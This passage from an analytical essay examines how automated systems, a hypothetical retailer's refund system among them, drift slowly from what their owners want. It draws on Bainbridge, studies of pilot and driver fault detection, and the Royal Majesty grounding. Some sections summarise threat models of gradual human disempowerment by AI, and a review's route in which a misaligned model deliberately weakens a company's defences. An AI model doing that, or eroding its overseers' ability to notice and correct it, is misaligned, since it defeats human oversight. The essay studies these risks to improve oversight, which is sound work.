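Something similar could happen at the retailer. Suppose the price of return postage rises all year, and the managers expect the system to keep the cost per case steady. The system can do this by refusing more claims. The monthly report then shows a steady cost, and the managers don't learn that postage and refusals have both risen. By Bainbridge's reasoning, they should watch the refusal rate, because that is what the system changes to hit its target.

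Bainbridge's argument doesn't fully carry over to value drift. In a plant, the target is normally right and the controller masks a fault in the equipment. At the retailer, the target is part of the problem, so the controller can meet it without masking any fault. The managers might see the refusal rate rise and approve of it. Her argument explains how a departure can stay hidden, but not why people who see it might not recognise it as a departure.

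### Does more automation lengthen the delay?

More automation may lengthen the detection delay, since people who handle fewer cases have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. It could instead shorten the delay, because people who no longer handle routine cases have more attention for checking.

Much of Bainbridge's paper supports the prediction of a longer delay. She cites experiments on vigilance and writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also don't monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

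She also describes a difficulty that remains even when people pay attention. A company often automates a decision because a computer can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can. The person can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. During slow drift, nearly every decision may seem acceptable, such as refusing a claim because it is late or lacks a photograph.

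Manual work isn't complete protection either. Bainbridge writes that people who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for that work, but may be as poor as people monitoring automation at noticing changes in others. A refund clerk who reads claims all day could miss a rise in the company's refusal rate from 8% to 11%, because no single claim shows the rate.

The case for a shorter delay depends on what people do with the time automation saves. The results on workload and second tasks in the 2014 meta-analysis suggest they have some attention to spare. Suppose six clerks each approve 300 of the system's suggestions a week. The system wrongly refuses 2% of claims, or 36 a week, and the hurried clerks recognise one wrong refusal in 100, so they catch about one every three weeks.

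Suppose the retailer automates the approvals and keeps one person to decide 50 random claims a week from scratch, without seeing the system's answer. The sample contains about one wrong refusal a week, and the reviewer recognises 80% of them. This reviewer would find more than twice as many wrong refusals as the six clerks did, while checking less than 3% of the claims. With time for only 10 claims a week, the reviewer would find fewer than the clerks did.

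So the prediction of a shorter delay can be correct only if the owner spends some of the saved time on checking. The owner may instead dismiss the clerks and keep the savings. Partial automation may not even save much time. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. The delay could therefore be longest at a middle degree of automation, where clerks have too many suggestions to check any of them well.

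Recognising drift also takes more than finding one wrong refusal. Every refund department makes mistakes, so a supervisor who hears of one will probably correct it and move on. As with a Shewhart chart, a single case has to be extreme before it leads to action. Either prediction is about detection delay only if someone also combines the small cases and reports the result to a person who can act on it.

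Neither prediction is obviously right, and both could be true of different companies. Experiments that measure how long pilots take to notice a machine fault can help answer part of the question. A fair test for drift would also have to record how people used the time automation saved them.

### Recovery from a breakdown and from drift

After a breakdown, people resume a task whose purpose they already know, but it is hard to do well at short notice. Bainbridge explains that someone who takes over a plant needs manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and a picture of its current state, all of which suffer when a machine normally does the work. The picture takes time to build, so operators in manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who takes over suddenly must act on very little information.

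Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for plants that are cheap and simple to shut down. In other plants, operators may need frequent practice on a simulator or a short period of manual control in every shift. These measures address a lack of skill, current information or time. They would suit the March morning at the retailer, where recovery is complete once the queue is gone and the system works again.

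Staff have more time to recover from drift than from a breakdown, in that a few minutes make no difference. They can spend a day studying the system before they change anything. But they need to know about its past as well as its present, and they have to answer some questions that don't arise after a breakdown.

Agreeing on the original intent may be hard even with a written policy. Suppose the policy allows the retailer to refuse "excessive" returns. The system's definition of excessive has become stricter over the year, and two managers may disagree about when it became too strict. Some of the stricter rules may be improvements that the owners would have chosen if asked. The managers therefore have to separate drift from legitimate change after months of both happening together.

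They must also find a sound earlier state to return to. This is usually the last version that ran before a breakdown, but a year of drift may leave no obvious point at which the system became unsound, because each monthly version is only slightly worse than the one before. Going back to the first version would discard a year of improvements, such as better reading of receipts. If the retailer restores the old software but keeps tuning it on records of the past year's decisions, the same drift may return.

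Finally, they have to undo the decisions. If the system refused 1,000 claims a week for 40 weeks, they have 40,000 refusals to examine. At ten minutes each, this would take about 6,700 hours, or most of a year for four full-time employees. Under the loss formula, when drift is steady, the first 10 of the 40 weeks account for only a sixteenth of the loss. A retailer that can't tell exactly when the drift began could therefore start with the most recent refusals and still repair most of the financial harm, though customers it wrongly refused in the early weeks might reasonably object to being reviewed last.

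Bainbridge was already concerned that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This matters at least as much for drift, because the staff's new decisions on old claims are also the standard for correcting the system. If the staff learned the job from the system's decisions, they may consider its refusals correct. Regular practice would preserve their speed and judgment, but they wouldn't learn from it what the owners originally wanted.

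### The same argument about organizations and societies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human wants fairly well, though far from perfectly. People maintain this partly through deliberate choices such as voting, boycotts and strikes. These systems have also always needed human labour and thought, and the researchers think this less visible influence may be even more important. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers, for instance, has a reason to educate them and give them some political rights.

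Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence weaken if AI does more of this work. The systems could then drift away from what people want without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an attempt by AI to seize power. AI might also pursue the harmful outcomes that some markets and institutions already reward, and do so more effectively than people did. The researchers believe that humanity could eventually, and perhaps permanently, lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

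The argument about dependence on people also applies to the retailer. A clerk who knows nothing about the yearly refusal rate may still decline to send a letter that she thinks is unfair. If enough clerks do this, the retailer can't depart far from ordinary ideas of fairness, even though no manager designed their reluctance as a safeguard. The clerks' reluctance limits how fast the gap widens, and full automation removes that limit. This is a further reason to expect more harm from drift at higher degrees of automation, and it applies whether or not anyone monitors the system to limit how long the gap lasts.

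Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might not stop the process even if it harmed them. Firms that keep strict human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. People have less reason to learn skills that machines are about to acquire, so fewer people could take the work back. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Meanwhile, economic growth may look excellent by the usual measures. Gross domestic product would then be a proxy like the retailer's cost per case, and equally unhelpful as a warning.

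These incentives are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how strong they are or how fast the drift would be. Its most relevant figures are labour's share of US economic output, which has been around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending's share, which is about 70%. These figures support the claim that the economy has depended on people so far, but they can't show what would happen if that dependence ended. The researchers say the importance of this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen the economy without it.

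Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks of AI catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a large, abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that causes human extinction or permanently limits humanity's potential. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that weaken institutions, markets and trust until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. These disruptions include some that people usually regard as social problems, such as disinformation, surveillance and the displacement of workers.

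Accumulative risk, like decisive risk, ends in a sudden event, but gradual weakening beforehand determines how much damage the event does. In the formula for breakdowns, D therefore increases over time. At the retailer, a one-day breakdown in the third year of full automation might cost far more than the same breakdown in the first year, because the last experienced clerks have left. Slow and sudden losses can therefore be parts of one process, and an owner who estimates D only once, when buying the system, will set it too low. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to estimate how much weakening is too much, so her hypothesis explains how such a collapse could occur but not how close one is.

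*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. It further distinguishes harm caused by a model failing at something people want from harm caused by a model succeeding at something they don't want. This second distinction is about competence rather than speed, since a competent system can do harm suddenly and an incompetent one can do it slowly, as the misread receipts showed. Value drift is gradual, and its harm comes from a competent system.

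Barrett and colleagues' review is the closest of these works to a single organization's situation. It examines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The six reviewers asked, among other things, whether severe harm could arise in other ways.

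One of the routes they describe begins with a team using AI for low-risk tasks such as writing documentation and testing small pieces of code. The AI does well, so the team gives it more freedom and checks it less. In time it takes over tasks that senior engineers used to do, and eventually it writes most of the new software. The engineers no longer understand their own systems well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong. The reviewers call this a functional loss of control and say it could happen even with a fully aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend.

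This is close to the loss of situation awareness in the lumberjack account, but spread over a whole company and several years. It isn't value drift, because the company's oversight declines while the model's aim stays the same. The decline does no harm while the software is sound. If the software later departs from what the company wants, however, the departure will last longer and do more harm. Barrett and colleagues similarly treat weakened oversight as a precursor that makes later harm more likely and more severe.

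The reviewers consider this route highly plausible where there is no strong oversight. They rate the routes in which a misaligned model deliberately weakens the company's defences as only low to moderate in plausibility, though rising. These ratings are the expert judgments of reviewers who worked about one day a week for three months, developed the routes in group discussions, and had limited contact with Google DeepMind. They argue that drift of this kind is well documented in other safety-conscious industries, so the strength of their case for it depends largely on the findings of accident research in those industries.

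### Would people really let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios, especially those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out the people who would resist them. In his view, they describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and show society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks this is unlikely because people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back.

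His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and strikes by Hollywood writers. He expects the outcome to differ between the European Union, China and the United States because their laws and institutions differ. He also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself provoke a "social singularity", a social upheaval large enough to redirect AI's development.

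In the formula for drift, the gap widens at the same rate however large it becomes. If Jedlička is right about resistance, this needs correcting. If complaints and objections reverse 5% of the existing gap each week, while pressure to cut costs still adds $1,000 to it, the weekly loss levels off near $20,000, where the two balance. After 80 weeks, the retailer has lost about $1.2 million instead of $3.2 million. This resistance keeps the gap from growing indefinitely but leaves a nearly fixed gap. Ending the loss would still require removing the pressure that causes it.

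Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and elections, and explain why they expect these to become weaker. A strike has less force, for instance, if AI can do the strikers' jobs. In terms of the example, they expect the 5% to shrink as automation increases. But Jedlička shows that they say little about what people would do before that happens. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, particularly whether people would organize while employers and governments still depended on them.

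History is only of limited help with that question. Jedlička presents his examples as aids to thinking and acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they have often done so before. His examples make it hard to believe that a major loss of jobs or rights would pass without conflict, but they don't show that the conflict would solve the problem.

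The critique is also more convincing for harms that people can easily recognise. The Luddites knew which machines threatened their work and where to find them, but a customer whose claim is wrongly refused sees one courteous letter and cannot tell whether the retailer refused a similar claim last year. Resistance could still begin if customers compared their letters online, or if a journalist or regulator collected them. Until then, customers may be harmed without having a shared grievance.

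Jedlička allows for such a delay. He notes that some risks become clear only once a technology is deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change. He also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. The length of that period matters a great deal to an owner or a customer. If the retailer's customers forced a correction in week 80, and nothing had slowed the drift before then, the correction would have come after a loss of $3.2 million.

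## Experiments on slow and silent faults

In the formula for drift, the loss grows with the square of the time before someone corrects the system, so it depends heavily on how long people take to notice. Researchers have measured these delays since the 1960s, first in simple steering tasks and flight simulators and later with cars, decision aids and robots. In a typical experiment, a machine goes wrong without an alert, and the researchers time how long a person takes to react. These faults last for seconds or minutes, whereas the retailer's drift lasts for months.

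### Slow faults and hidden faults

Pilots usually react sooner to a violent fault than to a gentle one. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews research on how people detect failures in automated systems, most of it with pilots. In one of the experiments, Beringer and Harris exposed 24 pilots to four malfunctions in a simulator. The pilots took these times to recognise or first respond to them:

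| Malfunction | Fastest response | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway roll servo, tipping the aircraft sideways at 12 to 15 degrees a second | 1.09 seconds | 4.88 seconds |
| Runaway pitch, forcing the nose down | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Slow pitch fault, at 0.2 degrees a second | 0.33 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
| Slowly drifting attitude indicator | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |

The attitude indicator shows whether the aircraft is level. One pilot took more than four minutes to recognise that the indicator was drifting, possibly because pilots normally use it to check whether something else is wrong. The 0.33-second detection time for the slow pitch fault is probably too short to be real, since the nose would have moved less than a tenth of a degree in that time.

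In a 1968 experiment, Vreuls and colleagues made an autopilot fail during simulated landings. Sometimes it gently steered the aircraft off course, by a quarter of a degree a second, and pilots missed 5 of 216 of these failures. At other times it went dead, and pilots missed 39 of 216. Without a warning light, they took 15.7 seconds on average to notice a dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to notice the gentle drift.

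An autopilot that goes dead fails completely and at once, but an aircraft in steady flight may hold its course for a while with nothing steering it, so the pilot has little to see. By contrast, the gentle drift moves the aircraft from the start. Fast faults may therefore be easier to detect largely because they tend to be more visible. At the retailer, a software update could change the standard for refusing claims overnight. Staff who looked only at reply times and cost per case would be no more likely to notice this than a change spread over a year.

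### Watching a machine and doing the work

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people notice a fault sooner when they do the task themselves. In the late 1970s, Kessel and Wickens had volunteers either follow a moving target with a joystick or watch an automatic system follow it. Partway through, the experimenters changed how the controlled object responded. Volunteers who steered detected the change sooner and more accurately than those who watched, and several later experiments gave the same result.

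Kessel and Wickens suspected that the feel of the joystick gave the active group an advantage, but people did no worse with a joystick that offered no resistance. In a later experiment, they gave volunteers a second task. Mental arithmetic made the watchers worse at detecting faults, while a second steering task made the active group worse at it. The researchers concluded that automation doesn't necessarily reduce people's workload, and may only change which mental resources the work requires.

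Ephrath and Curry found the reverse with 15 professional pilots, who landed a simulator with no outside view. The pilots flew entirely by hand, entirely on autopilot, or with the autopilot controlling only one axis (side-to-side or up-and-down movement). They took longer to notice failures in an axis they were controlling by hand and missed some of them, but they never missed a failure in an axis the autopilot controlled.

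In 1981, Rouse proposed a way to reconcile these findings: doing the task helps a person detect a fault if the work provides clues to it and leaves enough spare attention to use them. Otherwise, the work only takes attention away from looking for faults. Following a target is simple and gives immediate clues, whereas landing an aircraft by hand is demanding. Gawron considers this explanation very plausible, but it was made after the fact, and the experiments differed in many ways besides workload.

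Another result is harder to reconcile with Rouse's account. Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues had people do two tasks by hand while looking after an engine. Those who managed the engine manually detected 70% of its malfunctions, compared with less than 40% for those who monitored an automated system that managed it. Pilots who monitored the automated system did somewhat better but still detected less than 60%. The participants were busy in either case, so according to Rouse, managing the engine manually should have helped them detect malfunctions only if it gave them very good clues about the engine.

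The rival predictions about the refund clerks also depend on Rouse's two conditions: whether wrong refusals look different from right ones, and whether the clerks have time to check.

### Faults that an autopilot masks

An autopilot can hide a growing fault by correcting for it, as Bainbridge argued about industrial controllers. Van den Eijkel's *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (2023) describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in February 1985. The autopilot kept steering against the resulting roll while the aircraft lost speed. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Official guidance for smaller aircraft now warns that an autopilot may mask changes in handling that pilots could otherwise feel, and advises pilots to consider flying by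 hand when they see ice on the aircraft.

Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested whether flying by hand helps pilots detect problems. Twenty airline pilots flew a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. In one scenario, the left engine lost all power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice buildup gradually made the elevator, which controls pitch, less effective, so the nose tended to rise.

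Each pilot flew both scenarios once by hand and once on autopilot, with four other flights in between to make the faults harder to anticipate. The researchers said they wanted to evaluate the simulator's realism, and asked the pilots to talk as if a co-pilot were present and to call out anything abnormal.

| Fault | Control | Average time to notice | Most common first clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 seconds | Engine pressure reading (13 of 20 pilots) |
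| Engine failure | By hand | 20.8 seconds | Motion of the aircraft (13 of 20) |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 seconds | Movement of the control column (12 of 20) |
| Icing | By hand | 69.8 seconds | Tendency of the nose to rise (20 of 20) |

For the engine failure, it made no difference whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying. With the autopilot on, the aircraft's motion gave fewer clues to the fault, but the pilots seem to have used their spare attention to watch the engine instruments. Optimists about automation predict this benefit, and here it depended on an instrument that showed the fault directly.

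The icing had no such display. Pilots noticed it about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand than on autopilot, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058). The late detections are more worrying than this average difference. On autopilot, eight pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it. A clerk could similarly adjust, claim by claim, to an increasingly harsh standard without noticing the change.

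During the icing scenario on autopilot, 13 pilots kept their hands on the control column, which moved as the autopilot made corrections. They noticed the problem 23 seconds earlier on average than the seven who did not hold the column. Only two of the 13 noticed as late as the stall, compared with six of the seven. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may also have been more likely to hold the column. The 23-second difference is still almost three times as large as the one between autopilot and manual flight, which suggests that the delay depends heavily on whether people can tell how much the automation is correcting. According to van den Eijkel and colleagues, newer aircraft are moving to controls that do not move with the autopilot, which would remove this clue.

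Pilots who noticed a fault did not always identify its cause. All the pilots identified the engine failure, but only six suggested icing as the cause of the pitch problem. Others suspected a jammed elevator, a trim system fault or shifted cargo. Vreuls and colleagues had also seen pilots misjudge which axis had failed, disconnect the wrong one, or switch off the whole autopilot.

More automation may also make this part of recovery harder. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two aids. One aid required them to enter values from the affected systems, while the other diagnosed the fault by itself. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed the aids, students who had entered the values themselves also approached problems more systematically.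 The retailer would need staff with this kind of skill to work out why the refusal rate had risen.

### Silent failures in cars

Driving experiments show in more detail how people respond to faults of different speeds. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), people supervised a simulated car as it steered itself around a bend. At some point, the steering developed a small, constant error, and the car began to drift toward the edge of the road without any alarm. The drivers had to take over in time to keep the car on the road.

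The researchers measured the severity of each failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. For each extra second available, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to react and had about 0.36 seconds more to spare. According to the fitted line, a driver with four seconds available takes over after about 2.2 seconds, with 1.8 to spare, and a driver with eight seconds takes over after about 4.8, with 3.2 to spare.

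So drivers reacted later to slower faults but were safer when they did. Mole and colleagues think drivers may respond to accumulated error, so that a small error over a long time has the same effect as a large error over a short time. If they do, people can detect a slow departure before it becomes large, roughly as a CUSUM chart does. But drivers can compare the car's position with the fixed edges of the road, whereas a refund supervisor has to remember or look up last year's standard.

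The safety advantage of slow drift also depends on how the harm arises. A car that drifts within its lane has not yet hurt anyone, but the retailer's customers lose money from the first wrong refusal. The drivers took roughly twice as long to react when the drift was half as fast. If refund staff took exactly twice as long, the slower drift would cost twice as much in total, by the formula for drift.

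Listening for particular letters in a stream of spoken letters reduced the drivers' safety margin by about a tenth of a second. Differences between the same driver's responses to similar failures accounted for 61% of the total variation, and differences between drivers accounted for 35%. Choosing the most alert people as supervisors would therefore leave much of the unpredictability in place.

Drivers in this experiment left the road in only 0.25% of trials. However, every trial contained a steering error, sometimes a negligible one, so the drivers had good reason to be alert. In about 14% of trials, the 15 seconds ran out before the driver had taken over, which makes the results less informative about very mild faults. In simulations of failures that could plausibly happen on real roads, the researchers' model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

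Mole and colleagues also describe earlier work by Piccinini and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. When the cruise control failed silently, drivers took longer to brake than in manual driving. They also took longer when the failure was less urgent.

### How large a loss of reliability people notice

A pilot or driver can often detect a fault by watching one continuous movement. A decision aid makes separate errors, and even one that works properly makes some, so people have to judge whether the errors have become more frequent, as the retailer would have to do with its refusals.

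*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reliability an aid must lose before people report the loss. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time. After at least 60 training trials, its reliability fell without warning by 5 or 10 percentage points, or stayed the same. Over the next 100 trials, participants checked the aid's individual answers and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become less reliable overall.

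Tan and colleagues calculated how large a drop would give people a 50% chance of reporting it. After 60 trials, it was 6.4 points for the aid that started at 75% and 7.1 points for the aid that started at 90%. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 and 4.6 points. People needed a smaller drop the longer they watched, but by the end they needed a larger one if the aid had started at 90%. The researchers suggest that a good record leads people to treat the first extra errors as chance.

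That does not mean that a good record made people worse at telling a real decline from none. The researchers' fitted model also gives the chance that a typical participant would report a failure within 100 trials:

| Actual drop | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the weaker aid, people often reported a decline that had not happened. This partly explains the low figure of 2.5 points, since a drop only had to raise the chance of a report from 31% to 50%. People using the better aid were about six times as likely to report a decline when accuracy fell by five points as when it did not fall, compared with about twice as likely for the weaker aid. This difference is reasonable, because five extra errors in 100 trials are easier to notice when an aid usually makes 10 than when it usually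 makes 25.

A system's good record can do more harm when people do not check every answer. Gawron reports that in another experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues, the more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its failures people detected. Participants in the scratch experiment checked the aid's answers as part of the task, which gave them the evidence to judge it, but someone who trusts a system enough to stop checking loses that evidence.

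This suggests one way the trade-off could extend to slow faults. If more automation improves routine performance, people see a longer run of good results, and they may then check less or need more evidence before they report a problem. A later decline might therefore go unreported for longer.

Two features of the scratch experiment made detection easier than it would be at the retailer. Participants knew they were looking for a decline and had a button for reporting it. Reliability also fell in a single step and stayed down. A sudden drop of five percentage points produces an average of five extra errors over 100 trials, but a decline that grows steadily to five points by the last trial produces only about half as many. A gradual decline would also have given participants no clear difference between before and after.

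### Late judgments and hasty ones

People's beliefs about a machine do not always keep up with its performance. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, asked people to classify ships with automated advice. The reliability of the advice switched between high and low in one experiment, and in another it dropped by various amounts and then recovered. People's estimates did not match the true reliability at first, and a period of bad advice lowered their estimates even after the advice was good again. Tan and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that people learn from experience but often lag behind the system's true state.

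According to Hutchinson and colleagues, people accepted more advice from automation when they thought it was more reliable than themselves. But after a period of low reliability, how often they accepted its advice no longer matched how reliable they thought it was. A retailer that surveyed its clerks about the refund system might therefore learn little about how often they overrule it.

Most of these experiments used sudden changes. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, came closer to testing a gradual decline. Participants judged whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange, with a recommendation from an automated aid. For one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% over 300 trials, in steps of 10 percentage points. This group's trust started high and fell as the aid got worse.

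But trust also fell in a group whose aid improved from 50% to 100% accuracy. It rose only in a later experiment, where the aid started at 70%. A fall in trust therefore did not reliably show that the aid was getting worse. The decline in accuracy was also steep compared with value drift, and the researchers had told participants that the aid's accuracy might vary from one location to the next.

People sometimes judge too soon whether a robot's reliability has changed. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 20 people in virtual reality watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins. The arm's accuracy either stayed the same or changed instantly by 25 or 50 points, and participants had to say whether it had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. They were right 36.1% of the time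 when nothing had changed, 47.9% after a 25-point change and 66.7% after a 50-point change. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

The participants typically decided after watching the robot sort five to seven more objects, which is too few to be confident about most of these changes. They decided about equally quickly when the change was large, small or absent. Participants who watched for longer tended to be more accurate.

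Furuya and colleagues compare their participants with someone who simply counts the robot's successes. When accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, for example, someone who reported a change after at least four successes in six attempts would detect it 83% of the time, while participants were right only half the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because a robot that stayed at 50% accuracy would also get at least four out of six about 34% of the time, so this rule would report many changes that had not happened. Still, participants clearly felt sure on very little evidence.

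Late and hasty judgments could both lengthen the delay at the retailer. If clerks often report a change in the refund system after a few odd refusals, and most of the reports are wrong, managers may stop investigating them. They could then ignore a correct report of drift.

### Automation, speed and a change of aim

None of these experiments directly tests whether more automation makes slow faults disproportionately harmful, which would require varying the degree of automation and the speed of the fault separately in the same task. Van den Eijkel and colleagues varied who was flying, but both of their faults were gradual and differed in visibility as well as speed. Mole and colleagues varied how quickly the car left the road but used only one level of automation. *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, another driving study, compares silent failures with announced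 ones at two levels of urgency.

The air traffic experiments by Griffiths and colleagues and by Bowden and colleagues compared degrees of automation when failures were silent. But each failure was a single missed conflict, and the automation did not gradually miss more of them. The braking results of Piccinini and colleagues come closest to the required comparison, since drivers responded more slowly both with automation and when the failure was less urgent. But these two separate effects do not show whether automation adds more delay when the fault is slower.

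This matters because a delay measured in seconds could carry over to months in two ways. Suppose people doing a task by hand notice a fault in 10 seconds, and people monitoring automation take 15. If automation always adds five seconds, it makes almost no difference to drift that takes 40 weeks to notice. If it always lengthens the delay by half, the retailer will notice after 60 weeks instead of 40, and its loss from steady drift will be 2.25 times as large. An experiment that tests several speeds of fault at each degree of automation could show which pattern is closer to the truth, at least over minutes or hours.

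A larger gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tests a change in the system's aim. The right result is fixed in all of them. The aircraft should fly safely, the car should stay on the road, and the robot should put each object in the correct bin. The closest case in driving is *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which studies how displays can help drivers during silent failures. In the failures it covers, the car stays under automatic control while its picture of the road is wrong or its planned path conflicts with a hazard, and the driver may think it is driving normally. But the car's purpose has not changed, and anyone who sees the hazard knows that the car should avoid it.

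The scratch experiment also partly matches value drift in the kind of errors the aid made, which were missed scratches in some scenarios and false alarms in others. An aid that misses more and more scratches could look just like one whose aim has shifted toward passing as many screens as possible. Tan and colleagues pooled the two kinds of error in their model, so it cannot show whether people notice a decline more easily when all the errors are of one kind. In both kinds of scenario, participants could also compare each answer with the screen in front of them.

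A similar task could test value drift if the right answer depended on what the manufacturer wanted. The researchers might tell participants that the company rejects only scratches that would bother a customer, and have the aid gradually accept longer scratches while a display showed output rising. Each decision would be debatable. If people noticed this shift as readily as they notice an equal number of random errors, the findings on reliability would be a fair guide to drift. If they adopted the aid's standard instead, those findings would overstate how well people detect drift.

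## Case reports of automated functions that went wrong unnoticed

The experiments on slow faults lasted minutes or hours, and many participants had some reason to expect trouble. Investigators and outside researchers have also studied faults that lasted days or years in ordinary workplaces. Three well-documented cases involve a ship's navigation system, a health-care algorithm and a government debt scheme, each of which kept running and appeared to do its job while doing something else.

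### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The main account is the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

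The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston, a trip of about 41 hours. Its autopilot used positions from a GPS receiver to follow a programmed track and correct for wind and current. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour and otherwise relied on a display that showed the ship on a map of its route.

About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading, ignoring wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. For the rest of the voyage, the autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions.

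A wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship 17 miles off its track in about 33 and a half hours. The error grew by roughly half a mile an hour, while the ship was travelling at 14 to 19 miles an hour.

The officers had several safeguards, but two depended on the faulty data. A loud alarm would sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. The GPS receiver was now making essentially the same calculation from the same speed and heading, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. The officers also plotted their hourly positions from the GPS receiver, so the plots fell on the planned track. The retailer's control chart would fail in a similar way if its baseline moved along with the drift.

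The depth alarm did not depend on GPS. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage it was still at 0 metres, the setting for harbours. At the usual setting, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

Another independent check was Loran-C, a receiver that used radio signals from stations on land. It showed the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart. If the error grew steadily, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

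Signs of trouble were visible in the last hours. The chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, far to the west. After the second officer took over the watch, lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. The second officer acknowledged the report but took no action. He never saw the next buoy, but when the captain asked, he said he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Later the lookouts reported blue and white water straight ahead, and again he did nothing.

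At 22:20 the ship swerved. The captain ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, but the ship ran aground five minutes after the swerve. He had the two receivers checked only after the grounding, and learned that the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles. Tugboats freed the ship almost a day later, and it returned to service on 24 June. The grounding caused about $2 million in structural damage and $5 million in lost revenue. No one was injured.

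The NTSB attributed the accident to inadequate training, poor design, the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It suggested that the officers may have seen no need for a second source of position because the GPS had been reliable for more than three years. Earlier GPS problems on the ship had usually set off the loud alarm, so the officers had reason to trust the system when the alarm was silent.

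This was a silent fault. The programmed track was correct throughout, and any officer who learned the ship's true position would have known what to do. The case fits the lumberjack account because the officers relied on a machine to navigate and no longer knew where they were. But there is no less automated bridge to compare it with, and the hourly plots are a reason to doubt that more manual work would have been enough. The officers made those plots by hand, but this didn't reveal the error because they took the coordinates from the machine they were supposed to check.

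### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

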